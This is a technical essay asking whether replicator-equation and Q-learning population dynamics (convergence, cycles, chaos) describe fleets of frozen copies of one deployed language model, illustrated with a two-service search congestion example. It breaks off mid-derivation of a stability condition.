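# Do replicator-dynamics predictions for Q-learning populations describe many copies of one deployed AI model?

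## Q-learning, population games and deployed models

Q-learning is a method for learning by trial and error which of several actions brings the highest reward. When many Q-learning programs act in the same setting, each program's results depend on what the others do. Researchers often model the average behaviour of such a group with a replicator equation, taken from evolutionary biology, in which an action's share of the population grows when its reward is above average. The equation can predict that the group's behaviour settles down, cycles or becomes chaotic. Companies now run language models in a seemingly similar setting, where many copies of one model work at the same time and draw on the same resources. But a Q-learner's internal numbers change after every action, while a deployed model's numbers normally stay fixed after training. It is an open question whether the predictions also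 apply to these copies, and few authors have addressed it directly.

Suppose ten thousand copies of one assistant each need to look something up every minute, and each can use either of two search services, A and B. Both services slow down when crowded. If x is the share of copies that choose A, then A answers in 1 + 4x seconds and B in 2 + 4(1 − x) seconds. With 80% of the copies on A, a search takes 4.2 seconds on A and 2.8 seconds on B, so a copy on A would get a faster answer by switching. If too many switch, B becomes slower than A. Over time, the share on A might settle near some level, rise and fall in a regular cycle, or keep changing without ever repeating a pattern.

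The delays here are invented, but the problem is familiar. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) gives data routers and drivers as examples of agents choosing paths that get slower as more agents use them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studies language models in a network resource allocation game.

### Games with many small players

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players each choose an action, and each player's payoff, a number measuring its result, depends on everyone's choices. In the search case, a natural payoff is the negative of the delay, so an answer after 4.2 seconds is worth −4.2. A player's strategy assigns a probability to each available action, and it is mixed if more than one action has a nonzero probability. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain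 by changing only its own strategy.

Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) illustrate the idea with very small games in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; the first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit a player who favours either side, so in the only equilibrium both players choose at random with even odds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though it leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation.

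Tracking ten thousand separate strategies would be impractical, and a population game removes most of that detail. *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions for such a game: the agents are many, each is so small that its choice has little or no effect on any other agent, and they are anonymous, meaning that swapping their labels changes nothing. An agent's payoff then depends only on its own action and on the population state, which is the share of agents taking each action. With two services, the state is the single number x. The ten thousand copies seem to meet these conditions, since each service's speed depends on its load and not on which copies send the searches. The conditions do not require the agents to decide independently, which matters when all of them run the same model.

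The standard example, from Sandholm's *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015), is a population of commuters who each pick a route to work through a road network. Each commuter's payoff is minus the total delay on their route, and the delay on each road depends on how many people use it. Game theorists call this a congestion game, and the game with the two search services is about the simplest one.

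A population is at a Nash equilibrium when every action in use does at least as well as every other action. Here that means the two services have equal delays, so 1 + 4x = 6 − 4x, which gives x = 0.625. With 62.5% of the copies on A, both services take 3.5 seconds and no copy gains by switching.

The equilibrium determines the share of copies that use A, but not how each copy behaves. Perhaps 6,250 copies always use A and the rest always use B, or perhaps every copy picks A with probability 0.625 each time. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) mentions a result of the first kind for the El Farol bar problem, in which each person wants to visit a bar only when it is not too full. Whitehead showed that a reinforcement-learning model predicts that the population splits into people who always go and people who never do.

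The equilibrium also does not explain how a population would reach it. Sandholm notes that every population game has at least one equilibrium, but regards it as too demanding to assume that players fully understand the game and correctly anticipate everyone else, particularly when there are many players. The alternative is to specify how agents revise their choices and then work out how the population changes. Q-learning is one way to specify this, but a frozen language model may pick a search service in quite a different way.

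### How a Q-learner chooses

Watkins and Dayan introduced Q-learning for agents that move through changing situations, where an action now affects what choices come later. In the search case each minute's choice looks like the last, so there is no later situation to plan for and a shorter version of the algorithm is enough. The agent keeps one number for each action, its Q-value, which is a running estimate of the reward the action brings. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it revises that action's Q-value:

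Q becomes (1 − α)Q + αr

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new reward. With α = 0.1, the latest reward counts for 10% of the estimate, the one before it for 9%, the one before that for 8.1%, and so on, never quite reaching zero. The agent updates only its estimate for the action it took, because it has no new information about the others.

To choose, the agent turns its Q-values into probabilities. The usual formula is the softmax rule, which many papers call Boltzmann exploration:

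probability of A = exp(Q_A / T) / [exp(Q_A / T) + exp(Q_B / T)]

T is the exploration temperature. A high T makes the choice close to a coin flip, while at low T the agent almost always takes the action with the higher Q-value. Hu and colleagues multiply by their temperature instead of dividing by it, so in their paper a higher temperature means a less random agent. Some randomness is useful because an agent that always took the action with the higher Q-value would never detect that the other service had become faster.

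Suppose an agent has Q_A = −3 and Q_B = −4, meaning it expects a search to take about three seconds with A and four with B, and let α = 0.1 and T = 0.5. The softmax rule gives it an 88% chance of choosing A. It chooses A, but so do 80% of all agents, so the search takes 4.2 seconds. The new Q_A is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−4.2) = −3.12. Q_B stays at −4, although B would have answered in 2.8 seconds. The agent's chance of choosing A next time falls to 85%, a small move in the right direction, but it still overestimates B's search time by 1.2 seconds.

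With a temperature of 2, the same agent would have started at 62% instead of 88%, and so would have tried B much sooner.

All the other agents are adjusting too, which changes the delays that each agent is trying to estimate. Bloembergen and colleagues describe each learner in such a group as pursuing a moving target. A group can therefore behave in more interesting ways than a single Q-learner facing two services of constant speed. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) analyses a related learning rule under which a population choosing between just two resources can settle, cycle or become chaotic, depending on the rule's parameters.

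### What a deployed language model does

A language model is a large network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The trained model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The surrounding software draws one fragment at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Two copies given the same text can therefore produce different answers. A model's parameters are frozen if using the model does not change them.

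Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, write such an agent as y ~ π_θ(· | x, c). The agent draws its output y from a probability distribution π, which depends on the parameters θ, the current input x, and a "harness" c. The harness is everything developers wrap around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before any user's message), stored memories, libraries of skills, and control code. If θ is frozen, only x and c can vary.

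The context is the text that a copy reads before it acts, including its instructions, the history of the exchange and any stored notes. Control code is not part of the context, though it may determine what goes into it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's model Claude should behave, indicates that the context may include instructions from the business that built a product, messages from a user, documents, search results and the output of software tools.

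A complete example comes from Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, who had language models play a close relative of the search case, the minority game. In each round every player picks side A or side B; those on the less crowded side gain a point and the others lose one. Before choosing, each copy reads the rules, the winning sides of recent rounds, its own choices and payoffs in those rounds, and its total score. It may reason for up to three sentences and must then name a side. It does not see what the others are choosing, and it does not know which models they run. (Their pilot had eleven players, which is too few for a population game in the strict sense, since one player can turn a majority of six to five around.)

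The model's weights stay fixed across rounds, but its context changes every round. A Q-learner in its place would carry two numbers from one round to the next and revise them with a known formula. The copy carries text instead, and nobody wrote a formula for how that text becomes a choice between A and B.

Software that samples from a language model also has a setting called "temperature". It uses the same softmax formula, but applies it to the model's scores for fragments of text rather than to estimates of reward. Raising the setting generally makes the output more random, but how much it affects the choice of a search service depends on the model and its input.

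A copy is one running instance of a model, with the same parameters as the other copies but its own context. A fleet is all the running copies, of one or more deployed models, that affect one another's results. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) points out that instances of today's models have separate contexts and no shared memory, and that many last only long enough to finish one subtask. A copy that ends after a single search has no earlier delays to read, and a Q-learner that ended that soon would not learn anything either.

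The copies do share the same weights. Anthropic writes that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different purposes send it messages. Reinforcement-learning researchers use "policy" for what game theorists call a strategy, which is close to Anthropic's sense. When a developer changes how a model responds to a given context, the change applies to every copy in that context.

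### What can change in a fleet

If the weights are frozen, the share of copies on service A can still move. Four things can change:

1. The context. New delays, messages and notes enter what a copy reads. Some agents also rewrite their own prompts and memories in the light of feedback, which Chen and colleagues express as c_{t+1} = f(c_t, H_t): the next harness is a function of the present one and of the experience collected so far.
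2. The instructions and the model that users choose. Someone with a slow assistant may borrow a colleague's prompt or switch to another company's model. Each copy behaves as before, but the fleet contains a different mixture of copies.
3. The weights, through retraining. A developer may train the model further, perhaps on records of its use, and replace every copy with the new version.
4. The environment. Service B may add servers, or a third service may open. Hu and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a population game, where the reward for an action can depend on time as well as on the population state.

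*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides an agent more finely, listing tools and overall architecture alongside the model and its context as parts that experience can modify. A new tool fits the scheme above well enough, as part of the context if the agent makes it for itself and as one of the users' choices if somebody installs it. Customers usually cannot retrain the model, but according to *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), revising prompts, memory and control logic avoids retraining and works even without access to the weights.

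Whether the fleet settles, swings or drifts depends on which of these things changes, and how. Suppose that every copy reads the two delays from the previous minute and picks the service that was faster with probability 0.9. If 80% of the copies start on A, B is faster, so about 10% choose A in the next minute. A is then much faster, so about 90% choose it in the minute after that. The fleet keeps swinging between about 10% and 90% on A indefinitely, although the weights don't change and there are no Q-values. If the same copies could not see past delays, and nothing else in their contexts changed, their share on A would stay roughly constant. If the delays stayed hidden but users moved to a rival model whenever their searches were slow, the share could drift over weeks for reasons that no single copy's context would show.

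There are four views of what governs the behavior of many copies of one deployed model. The first is that frozen copies only apply a fixed rule from what they read to what they do, so an equation about learning doesn't describe them. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) test something like this view in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, which examines whether production models adapt to changing stakes or follow a relatively fixed strategy. The second is that copies learn within their context, where the record of past results plays part of the role that Q-values play in a Q-learner. The third is that selection happens outside the copies, among users and firms that keep whichever models and prompts earn more. Huynh and colleagues model this as payoff-biased imitation, in which one player adopts another's choice with a probability that rises with how much better the other did. The fourth is that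 copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment and to follow one another, so correlation and social influence matter more than payoffs.

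## How Q-learning leads to the replicator equation

The replicator equation began as a model of evolution, and its connection with learning came later. Imagine a large population of animals, each born with one behaviour that it passes on to all its offspring. Bloembergen and colleagues write x_i for the share of the population with behaviour i, f_i(x) for the fitness of that behaviour (its success in reproducing), and f̄(x) for the average fitness of the whole population. The replicator equation is then

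dx_i/dt = x_i [f_i(x) − f̄(x)]

The left-hand side is how fast the share changes. If a behaviour's fitness is 0.02 above the average, its share grows by 2% per unit of time. If its fitness is below the average, its share shrinks.

Fitness depends on x because an animal's success depends on what the others do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the standard example of hawks and doves, which compete in pairs for food. A hawk gets 2 against a dove but −1 against another hawk, because they fight. A dove gets 0 against a hawk and 1 against another dove. When only 20% of the animals are hawks, hawks average 1.4 and doves average 0.8, so the hawks' share grows. It stops growing when half the animals are hawks and both types average 0.5, even though each animal would get 1 if all were doves.

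The equation applies to the two search services if the service a copy uses replaces an animal's behaviour and the negative of the delay replaces fitness. With 80% of the copies on A, the payoffs are −4.2 on A and −2.8 on B, and the average is −3.92. The share on A then changes at a rate of 0.8 × (−4.2 + 3.92) = −0.224, so it is falling, as expected when A has the longer delay.

Under the replicator equation, a behaviour with a share of zero can never come back because it has no offspring, which makes more sense for animals than for learners. If every copy used A, the equation would keep them all on A, even though A would take 5 seconds and B only 2. A state like this, in which the shares don't change, is called a rest point. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation, but this rest point is not a Nash equilibrium.

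### Cross learning

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, derived the same equation from a model of learning, with no animals or offspring in it. The learning rule, known as Cross learning, is simpler than Q-learning. A Cross learner keeps no estimates of reward, only the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. When it takes action i and receives a reward r between 0 and 1, it makes two changes:

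x_i becomes x_i + r(1 − x_i)

x_k becomes x_k − r x_k, for every other action k

Suppose the learner has a 0.6 probability of choosing A, chooses it, and receives a reward of 0.5. The probability of A rises to 0.8 and that of B falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Since rewards are never negative, even a poor action becomes more likely after the learner takes it. The learner improves only because better actions gain more probability each time it takes them.

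The average effect of an update is easy to work out. Let r_i now stand for the average reward of action i. With probability x_i the learner takes action i, and x_i rises by r_i(1 − x_i) on average. With probability x_k it takes some other action k, and x_i falls by r_k x_i. Adding up these cases gives

expected change in x_i = x_i [r_i − Σ_k x_k r_k]

The sum Σ_k x_k r_k is the learner's average reward over all its actions, so this is the right-hand side of the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness.

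A single update can be far from this average, as the jump from 0.6 to 0.8 shows. Börgers and Sarin therefore take a limit in which each adjustment becomes very small and each unit of time contains many plays. Luck then averages out, and the learner's probabilities follow the smooth path of the replicator equation. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated two Cross learners with the adjustments multiplied by 0.001, and the learners' paths closely matched the equation.

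The result has limits. Garrido-Merchán states it for any fixed, finite stretch of time, which leaves open where a learner with a given step size ends up after an unlimited number of plays. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin also give conditions for the match. When these fail, the replicator equation still matters, but a second effect called probability matching enters as well. (In psychology, this term usually means choosing each option about as often as it pays off, instead of always choosing the best one.)

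### From Q-values to probabilities

A Q-learner updates its Q-values, and the softmax rule converts them into the probabilities of choosing each action. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, derived an equation for how those probabilities change. Sato and Crutchfield (2003), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, obtained a very similar one. The derivation takes four steps.

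**Step 1: make time continuous.** The Q-learning update is the same as Q_i(t + 1) = Q_i(t) + α[r_i(t) − Q_i(t)]. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, divide time into short intervals of length δt and replace α with αδt. During each interval the agent samples its actions and averages the rewards of each, and at the end it updates its Q-values. As δt shrinks to zero, the update becomes

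dQ_i/dt = α(r_i − Q_i)

Each Q-value moves toward the average reward of its action, quickly when the gap is large and slowly when it is small.

**Step 2: differentiate the softmax rule.** Taking logarithms of the rule gives ln x_i = Q_i/T − ln Σ_k exp(Q_k/T). Differentiating both sides with respect to time gives

(1/x_i) dx_i/dt = (1/T)[dQ_i/dt − Σ_k x_k dQ_k/dt]

An action therefore becomes more likely when its Q-value rises faster than the average Q-value. This looks like the replicator equation, with the Q-value's rate of change in place of fitness.

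**Step 3: insert the equation for the Q-values.** Replacing each dQ/dt with the expression from step 1 gives

(1/x_i) dx_i/dt = (α/T)[r_i − Σ_k x_k r_k] − (α/T)[Q_i − Σ_k x_k Q_k]

**Step 4: remove the Q-values.** Under the softmax rule, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between two Q-values: x_i/x_k = exp[(Q_i − Q_k)/T]. Hence Q_i − Q_k = T ln(x_i/x_k). Because the probabilities add up to 1, the last bracket in step 3 equals Σ_k x_k(Q_i − Q_k), which is T Σ_k x_k ln(x_i/x_k). The two Ts cancel, and turning the fraction upside down changes the minus sign to a plus. Multiplying both sides by x_i gives the final result:

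dx_i/dt = (α/T) x_i [r_i − Σ_k x_k r_k] + α x_i Σ_k x_k ln(x_k/x_i)

Researchers call this equation the Q-learning dynamics. It no longer contains the Q-values, so the agent's current probabilities and the average rewards are enough to calculate how the probabilities will change.

The form of the equation varies between papers. 't Hoen and Tuyls (2004), in *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics*, keep α but use the inverse of T. Kianercy and Galstyan measure time in units of T/α updates, as does *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021). This removes α from the equation and leaves T only in front of the logarithms.

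### Selection and exploration

The part of the equation that contains rewards is the selection term. It is the replicator equation multiplied by α/T, so a less random agent responds more strongly to differences in reward. The part with the logarithms is the exploration term, which raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. Tuyls and colleagues compare it to mutation, which keeps variety in a population while selection removes it. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, prove that when all rewards are zero, so that only the exploration term acts, entropy rises until every action is equally likely. (Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.)

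Take an agent with two actions that pay 1 and 0 on average. Let x_1 = 0.6 be the probability of the better action, with α = 0.1 and T = 0.5. The average reward is 0.6, so the selection term is (0.1/0.5) × 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.048. The exploration term is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.010. Together they raise x_1 by about 0.038 per unit of time, and here one unit of time corresponds to one update. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

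| x_1 | Selection | Exploration | Net change per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.042 | +0.018 | +0.060 |
| 0.60 | +0.048 | −0.010 | +0.038 |
| 0.88 | +0.021 | −0.021 | 0.000 |
| 0.95 | +0.010 | −0.014 | −0.004 |

When x_1, the agent's probability of taking the better action, is 0.95, it falls even though the rewards have not changed. It settles at about 0.88. Under the plain replicator equation, it would keep rising toward 1.

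The exploration term comes from forgetting as well as from random choice. The −Q_i in the step 1 equation makes old rewards fade. If all rewards fell to zero, the Q-values would shrink toward zero, and the softmax rule would bring the probabilities back to equal. Sato and Crutchfield give memory decay and sensitivity to reward separate parameters, so memory decay can be set to zero. An agent with no memory decay keeps a running total of its past rewards. It still chooses at random, but its equation has no exploration term and is the replicator equation up to a constant factor.

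### Quantal response equilibria

At a rest point where every action has some probability, selection and exploration cancel for each action. Setting the right-hand side to zero and rearranging gives

x_i = exp(r_i/T) / Σ_k exp(r_k/T)

This is the softmax rule with the true average rewards in place of the Q-values, because the Q-values stop moving only when each one equals the average reward of its action. In a game the rewards depend on everyone's probabilities, so the condition has to hold for all players at once. A set of strategies that satisfies it is a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, note that this equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium as T approaches zero, and gives all actions equal probability as T grows without limit.

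At temperatures in between, players sometimes take worse actions, which a Nash equilibrium does not allow. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 0.5, for example, each player in the quantal response equilibrium cooperates about 10% of the time instead of never. A Q-learner at this equilibrium correctly estimates that defecting has the higher payoff, and it cooperates only because the softmax rule gives every action some probability.

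For the two search services, the difference is smaller. If the copies were Q-learners with T = 0.5, they would be at rest with about 60% on A, compared with 62.5% at the Nash equilibrium. A search would then take 3.4 seconds on A and 3.6 on B. With T = 2, the share on A would be about 56%. Copies on B could save time by switching, but the saving is too small to overcome the randomness in their choices.

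The two kinds of equilibrium sometimes coincide. In matching pennies, playing each side with probability one half is the Nash equilibrium and also the quantal response equilibrium at every temperature. But Kianercy and Galstyan find games with a single Nash equilibrium in which the Q-learning dynamics have additional rest points over a range of temperatures. These additional rest points disappear as the temperatures approach zero.

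Yang and colleagues explain the condition another way. In a quantal response equilibrium, a player maximises its average payoff plus T times the entropy of its strategy. The higher T is, the more payoff the player gives up for a more varied strategy.

### One agent or a whole population

In the replicator equation for animals, x_i is the share of a population that plays strategy i, whereas in the derivation for Q-learning it is the probability that one agent takes action i. *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning* connects the two by treating the ideas in one person's mind as a population in which experience strengthens some and weakens others. On this reading, two Q-learners correspond to two populations, and each needs its own equation.

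To answer the question about fleets, we need the other reading, in which x is the share of all agents using service A. If every agent uses A with probability 0.6 and they choose independently, close to 60% of a very large population will use A. The share then matches the probability, so one equation describes both.

They are no longer interchangeable when the agents' probabilities differ. In the example with two actions that pay 1 and 0, if half the agents take the better action with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the overall share is still 60%. But for two actions the selection term is proportional to x_1(1 − x_1), which is 0.09 for one half and 0.21 for the other. The average is 0.15, compared with 0.24 if every agent were at 0.6. With the same α and T as before, the share rises by about 0.029 per unit of time instead of 0.038. The share alone is therefore not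 enough to predict how it will change. In the extreme case, where 60% of agents almost always take the better action and 40% almost never do, the selection term nearly vanishes.

In *Reinforcement learning in population games*, Lahkar and Seymour (2013) model a population of Cross learners. Instead of tracking a single share, they derive an equation for how the whole distribution of strategies across agents changes. The replicator equation is the special case in which all agents start with the same mixed strategy. In some of their coordination games, the equilibrium the population reaches depends on how much the agents' strategies differed at the start. In one of their two-action games, the average strategy settles at the equilibrium while the agents' strategies continue to differ.

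Two separate limits therefore remove randomness without making the agents alike. Making the learning steps small removes it from each agent's learning, and making the population large, which is the mean-field limit, removes it from the overall share.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation relies on five assumptions, and simulations can test how much each one matters.

1. Steps are small. Sato and Crutchfield assume that learning is so slow compared with play that the probabilities hardly change between updates. With α = 0.1, updating both Q-values once in the example above raises x_1 by 0.0376, very close to the 0.0383 from the equation. With α = 1 the true change would be 0.28, while the equation gives 0.38.
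2. The agent updates the value of every action at each step. A real Q-learner updates only the action it took, so its estimates of rarely chosen actions lag behind. On average, Q_i then moves at speed αx_i(r_i − Q_i) and not α(r_i − Q_i). Kaisers and Tuyls designed a variant, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, that divides each step by x_i to make up for this. According to Garrido-Merchán, the equation is the exact limit for that variant and an approximation for ordinary Q-learning.
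3. Agents differ only in their policies. They have the same actions and rewards, the same learning rate and the same temperature. A population with two kinds of learner needs an equation for each kind, and even among agents of one kind, the share is enough only if their policies also match.
4. Rewards equal their averages. The r_i in the equation is the mean reward of action i, given everyone's current probabilities. Sato and Crutchfield also assume independent choices when they calculate it. If ten thousand copies each use A with probability 0.6, independently, a search on A takes about 3.4 seconds. If one shared coin toss decided for all of them, with the same 60% chance of A, every search on A would take 5 seconds.
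5. Learning continues. The learning rate stays above zero, and the temperature stays constant.

The learning rate has a special place in the equation because it multiplies both terms:

dx_i/dt = α × {(1/T) x_i [r_i − Σ_k x_k r_k] + x_i Σ_k x_k ln(x_k/x_i)}

The expression inside the curly brackets does not depend on α, so halving α halves the speed at which the probabilities change and leaves their path unchanged. If α is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the population state, temperature and rewards, so the probabilities never change.

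This is consistent with the derivation, which lets the steps shrink toward zero, because the number of updates grows as the steps get smaller. A hundred updates with α = 0.001 have about the same effect as one with α = 0.1, but no number of updates with α = 0 has any effect. This is hard to see in the versions of the equation without α, because one unit of time in them contains T/α updates, and that number becomes infinite as α goes to zero. In Sato and Crutchfield's paper, α stands for memory decay instead, so setting it to zero gives an agent that never forgets and is still learning.

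A Q-learner with a learning rate of zero keeps choosing between A and B at random, with odds that never change, however slow either service becomes. The view that frozen copies only carry out a fixed rule starts from this case.

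## When the equation predicts convergence, cycles or chaos

If the learning rate is above zero, where the shares go depends mainly on the game and on the exploration temperature T. They may converge, approaching a rest point and staying near it. They may cycle, repeating the same states in order. In a two-step cycle, they alternate between two states. Or they may be chaotic, which means that a fixed rule determines every move, yet the motion never repeats, and two populations that start almost the same come to behave quite differently. The usual measure of this divergence is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate, and a positive value indicates chaos.

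For Q-learners with identical policies and two search services, the equation allows only convergence. Its only variable is x, the share on service A, and the value of x determines how fast x changes and in which direction. To cycle, x would have to pass through the same value once while rising and once while falling, but it can move in only one direction from any given value. A cycle needs a second variable, such as the share on a third service, or a rule that updates x in discrete steps.

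### Games in which interests align

Congestion games converge for a more general reason, which holds for any number of services. They are potential games, meaning that one function of the population state, the potential, captures every agent's incentive to switch. For the two search services, with delays of 1 + 4x and 2 + 4(1 − x) seconds, the function is

V(x) = x + 2x² + 2(1 − x) + 2(1 − x)²

The slope of V is 8x − 5, the delay on A minus the delay on B, so V falls whenever agents move to the faster service. The replicator equation for this game is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5 − 8x). Multiplying it by the slope shows that V changes at the rate −x(1 − x)(8x − 5)², which is never positive. V therefore keeps falling until x reaches the equilibrium at 0.625, where V is lowest. This rules out cycles, because V would have to rise again for x to return to an earlier value.

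The argument still holds with exploration. The Q-learning dynamics steadily lower V minus T times the entropy, instead of V, and this function is lowest at the quantal response equilibrium (60% on A when T = 0.5).

Some games with aligned interests have several rest points. One example is a coordination game, in which agents do better when they choose alike. Suppose Q-learners exchange notes in one of two formats, and each format's payoff equals the share of agents using it. Without exploration, whichever format starts with a majority takes over. With T = 0.3, the population still settles at one of two rest points, with about 95% of agents on one format or the other. Above T = 0.5, both of these rest points disappear, and the population settles at an even split wherever it started.

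Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, found the same pattern in large random games. Above a critical exploration temperature, Q-learners reached a single rest point. Below it, Q-learners with aligned payoffs reached different rest points from different starting points. Unrelated payoffs produced occasional cycles, and conflicting payoffs produced chaos. The critical temperature rose with the number of Q-learners and with the alignment of their payoffs.

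Chan and colleagues also cite Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) for a result that covers every finite game. If T is high enough, the Q-learning dynamics converge to a single rest point from any start that gives every action some probability. However, agents with a very high T gain little from what they have learned.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Cycles appear when interests conflict. In rock-paper-scissors, say a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and members of a large population meet at random. If 50% play rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so paper's share grows. Once paper is common, scissors does well, and then rock does well again.

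This never ends under the replicator equation. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Their proportional growth rates are s − p, r − s and p − r, which add up to zero, so the product r × p × s stays constant. The product starts at 0.03 in this example, but at the equilibrium, where each share is one third, it is 1/27, or about 0.037. The population therefore circles the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

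With any amount of exploration, the path stops circling and spirals into the equilibrium, slowly if T is small. This happens because the exploration term evens out the shares, so the product grows whenever they are unequal. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*. If agents in a network play a zero-sum game with each of their neighbours, so that one side's gain is the other's loss, the Q-learning dynamics converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium as long as every agent's T is above zero.

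Chaos requires a slightly more complex setup than rock-paper-scissors in one population. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who each learn their own strategy, with no exploration term. They also changed the payoff for a tie, so that one player gains ε and the other loses ε. The game remains zero-sum, and its only Nash equilibrium is still for both players to choose each action a third of the time.

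When ε was zero, the players' strategies wound regularly around the equilibrium. For ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, Sato and colleagues list Lyapunov exponents for five starts, which differ only in how often the first player initially plays paper (1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% of the time). Three of the five were chaotic at 0.25 and four at 0.5. The largest exponent was about 0.06 per unit of time, so a small difference roughly tripled every 16 to 18 units. Regular and chaotic starts lie so close together that nobody could tell in advance whether a given start is chaotic. In the chaotic cases, each player still earned the same average payoff as at the Nash equilibrium, though with larger swings.

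Since the game is zero-sum, a positive T would have removed this chaos. Sato and Crutchfield found another kind that persists with some exploration. They gave their learners a small memory decay of 0.01, which adds an exploration term, and let the two tie payoffs differ in size, so the game was no longer zero-sum. With tie payoffs of 0.5 and −0.365, the learners followed a chaotic path. With 0.5 and 0.025, they settled into a regular cycle. In some nearly zero-sum games, they reached the equilibrium.

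Changing how the players are connected can also produce chaos. In *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020) found chaos in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where ties are worth nothing, by linking three populations in a triangle. They also prove that symmetric games with two actions cannot produce such complex behaviour on any network.

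### Complicated games and many players

Rock-paper-scissors might be an unusual case. To see how common chaos is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 actions per player. They varied how strongly the players' payoffs opposed each other and how quickly the players forgot. In their model, the exploration temperature, which is the speed of forgetting divided by the sensitivity to payoffs, determines whether learning is stable.

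Learning settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. When the payoffs were unrelated and memory was long, the players usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most extreme case Galla and Farmer show, an action's probability could fall to 10⁻⁷² and later rise in a burst. Some paths looked complicated for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a short record can be misleading. They note that parameter values fitted to human players in experiments lie in or near the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used games with few actions.

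*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the analysis beyond two players and found that, in games of this type, the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. In these games, every player directly affects every other player, and the payoffs are random.

In a network, the number of neighbours matters more than the total number of agents. Hussain and colleagues prove that the Q-learning dynamics converge if, for every agent,

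T > δ × (number of neighbours)

where δ is the most that one neighbour's change of action can alter the agent's reward for any action. Hussain and Belardinelli simulated 50 agents playing a version of the Sato game. When the agents formed a ring, so that each had two neighbours, T ≈ 0.3 was enough for them to settle. When all 50 were connected to each other, they needed a much higher temperature. In random games, adding agents to a ring did not change the temperature required, but adding them to a fully connected network raised it.

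A population game is fully connected, so each of ten thousand agents has 9,999 neighbours, but it has very little influence on any of them. If one agent switches to search service A, it adds 4/10,000 of a second to everyone's delay there. Multiplying this by 9,999 neighbours gives about 4, so the condition guarantees convergence for T above 4. The threshold would be the same for a million agents if the services' capacity grew with their number. The condition is also much stricter than necessary here, since by the potential argument these agents converge at any temperature. Having many agents is therefore not enough on its own to produce the instability that Sanders and colleagues found.

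### Overshooting with discrete steps

So far the agents have learned in very small steps. Agents that react strongly to each new result can overshoot, and their behavior can then cycle or become chaotic even in the game with two services.

Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule that makes this easy to see. Each agent keeps a weight for each service and chooses a service with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it multiplies each weight by exp(−η × delay), where η is the step size. It does this for both services, so it has to know the delay on the one it did not use. The delay on A exceeds the delay on B by 8(x − 0.625) seconds. If all agents start alike, the share on A in the next round is

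x' = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

with b = 0.625, the equilibrium share, and a = 8η. The number a measures how strongly the population reacts to an imbalance. It grows with the step size and also with demand. If the number of agents doubled and the services stayed the same, each percentage point of the population would add twice as much delay, and a would double. (Because part of each delay is fixed, b would also move, to 0.5625.)

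Whether the population settles depends on the slope of this rule at the equilibrium, meaning the factor by which one round multiplies a small deviation from b. The slope is easiest to find from the logarithm of the odds, L = ln[x/(1 − x)], because the rule then becomes

L' = L − a(x − b)

Near the equilibrium, a small deviation d in the share changes L by d/[b(1 − b)]. After one round the deviation in L is d/[b(1 − b)] − ad. Multiplying by b(1 − b) turns this back into a deviation in the share:

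new deviation = [1 − a b(1 − b)] × old deviation

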